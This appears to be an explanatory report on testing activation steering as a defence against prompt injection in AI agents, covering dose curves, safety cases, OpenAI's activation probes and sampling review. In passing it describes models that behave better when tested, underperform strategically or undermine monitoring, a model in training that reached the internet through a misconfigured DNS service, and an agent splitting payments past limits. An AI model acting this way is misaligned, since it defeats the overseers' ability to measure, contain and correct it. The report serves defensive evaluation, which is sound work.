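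Regular drills can detect a complete failure of steering, whatever its cause. Suppose an operator runs 20 varied attacks each day against a copy of the assistant with dummy tools. If the attacks resemble the AgentDojo attacks on gpt-oss-20b, about 1.6 should succeed with steering on and 9.5 with it off. An alarm set at five successes would miss a complete failure about 1% of the time and give a false alarm in about 2% of drills. It would often miss a small loss of protection.

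### Tests to require before deployment

A company considering steering for an agent with real authority should ask for at least the following.

- The tests use the exact model, scaffold, tools and permissions that the company will deploy, with sessions as long as real ones.

- The supplier provides a full dose curve for that agent, with a check at every dose that the output still makes sense. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, gives an example of what can go wrong without this check. In one test of OLMo-2-7B, the effect on the agent was almost complete at a dose of 30 and gone at 43, because the output had broken down. The fitted curve suggested that the agent needed more than twice the chat dose, while a simpler estimate put the shift in the opposite direction. Pinto excluded the result.

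- Success means that the agent took the right action. The tests should count redirected payments, changed addresses and forwarded files separately, and whether the agent said it would behave safely shouldn't matter. A run that reaches its token limit is unfinished and shouldn't count as safe.

- The fitted vector beats random vectors of the same length. If the fitted vector were no better than the others, it would still come first among itself and k random ones with probability 1/(k + 1). Pinto's minimum of five random vectors leaves a one-in-six chance of this, and it takes 19 to bring the chance down to 5%.

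- The company sets the acceptable loss on ordinary tasks before seeing the results. In his searches for a dose, Russinovich set the minimum between 65% and 90% of normal performance, and an agent at the bottom of that range would be too unreliable for many jobs. The tasks should include some in which the right action is one that steering might suppress.

- Attackers know the vector and dose, and can keep trying for much longer than AutoDojo's six rounds.

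An independent team should hold the final test cases and run them only once, because even careful developers can fail to keep test cases separate from development cases. Of the 52 web-page cases Russinovich used for parameter manipulation, 12 differed from a development template only in letter case or a single space. He found this after the test and reported it, and it doesn't seem to have affected the results.

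### What goes into a safety case

Test results alone don't establish that an agent is safe enough to use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power rely on safety cases, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes as structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the argument to a particular context. A safety case for an assistant that summarises mail therefore wouldn't cover one that pays invoices.

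For the paying assistant, the argument might combine a measured failure rate with a spending limit. Suppose the company expects 100 attacks a year, the upper limit on the failure rate is 2.7%, and no compromised session can pay out more than $1,000. The expected loss is then at most

100 × 0.027 × $1,000 = $2,700 a year

The payment limit has to cover the whole session, because an agent may split a large payment into smaller ones, as Llama did in the banking tests by Yu and colleagues. The company would also need evidence for its estimate of 100 attacks, and steering does not record attempted attacks.

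OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation will be difficult. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

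According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines apply only to this kind of training, not deployment. They therefore don't set a standard for a steered assistant, though much of the advice would carry over. OpenAI recommends attacking its own containment to find gaps, keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, and building monitors that can pause a run automatically.

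Developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. An agent that behaves better when it knows it is being tested could make a weak steering vector look effective. Anthropic's sketches of safety cases go further and assume that developers can't rule out that a model is able to underperform strategically on tests or undermine monitoring.

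In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi lists further elements of OpenAI's guidelines, including recorded dissent, approval by senior leaders, the ability to roll back a model and an account of the remaining risks. He thinks the list is good but wouldn't be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants developers to treat an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. A company that relied on steering alone would struggle to do this, because it might never learn of the attempt.

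### Steering in research, probes in service

No developer seems to have disclosed steering as a safeguard in a deployed agent. This is only weak evidence that nobody uses it, since companies don't publish every detail of how they run their models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company now uses safety cases and organises its protections in four layers: the model's own alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring.

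Developers do steer models in research. Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to learn how emotion vectors affect blackmail and cheating. This work helps explain the model's behaviour but doesn't protect customers. The public steering service in *The Rogue Scalpel* let outsiders change a model's behaviour, but that doesn't show that steering works as a safeguard either.

OpenAI has disclosed that it uses classifiers to inspect activations at every token a model generates. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The whole monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the compute used by the activity it covers, far more than steering would add.

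OpenAI also checks for what the probes miss. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that a random 5% of the activity the probes pass goes to further review. If reviewers found three problems in that sample, OpenAI could estimate that the probes had missed about 60 in total. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and OpenAI's internal use of Codex skip the probes because of their sensitivity and go straight to an AI reviewer.

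An operator could review a random 5% of steered sessions in the same way, but this would often miss rare failures. If attackers had compromised 20 sessions, the sample would have about a 36% chance of containing none of them.

A real incident has also tested OpenAI's monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured DNS service, the system that looks up internet addresses. The monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. One success doesn't establish a detection rate, but steering has no comparable public record from operational use.

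### Medicine, robotics and infrastructure

There appears to be no published test of steering as a safeguard for agents in medicine, robotics or infrastructure. The nearest evidence comes from simulated banking, where AutoDojo's attacks on the steered gpt-oss-20b still succeeded nearly half the time.

Results from email and banking may transfer poorly to settings where ignoring retrieved text can be dangerous. Suppose a hospital agent reads a laboratory message telling staff to stop an infusion. The message is an instruction that arrives through a tool, and CounterSteer is designed to weaken the influence of such text. CounterSteer also made gpt-oss-20b worse at following ordinary instructions inside tool results. A hospital would need to test both whether the agent still acts on genuine warnings and whether it ignores planted ones.

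Doing nothing can be unsafe. An email assistant that stalls leaves a message unsent, but a robot might stall while holding a heavy load, and a grid controller might have only seconds to prevent a blackout. Tests for such systems would have to count delays and missed actions as possible harm, and include a backup that can take over if the steered agent stops.
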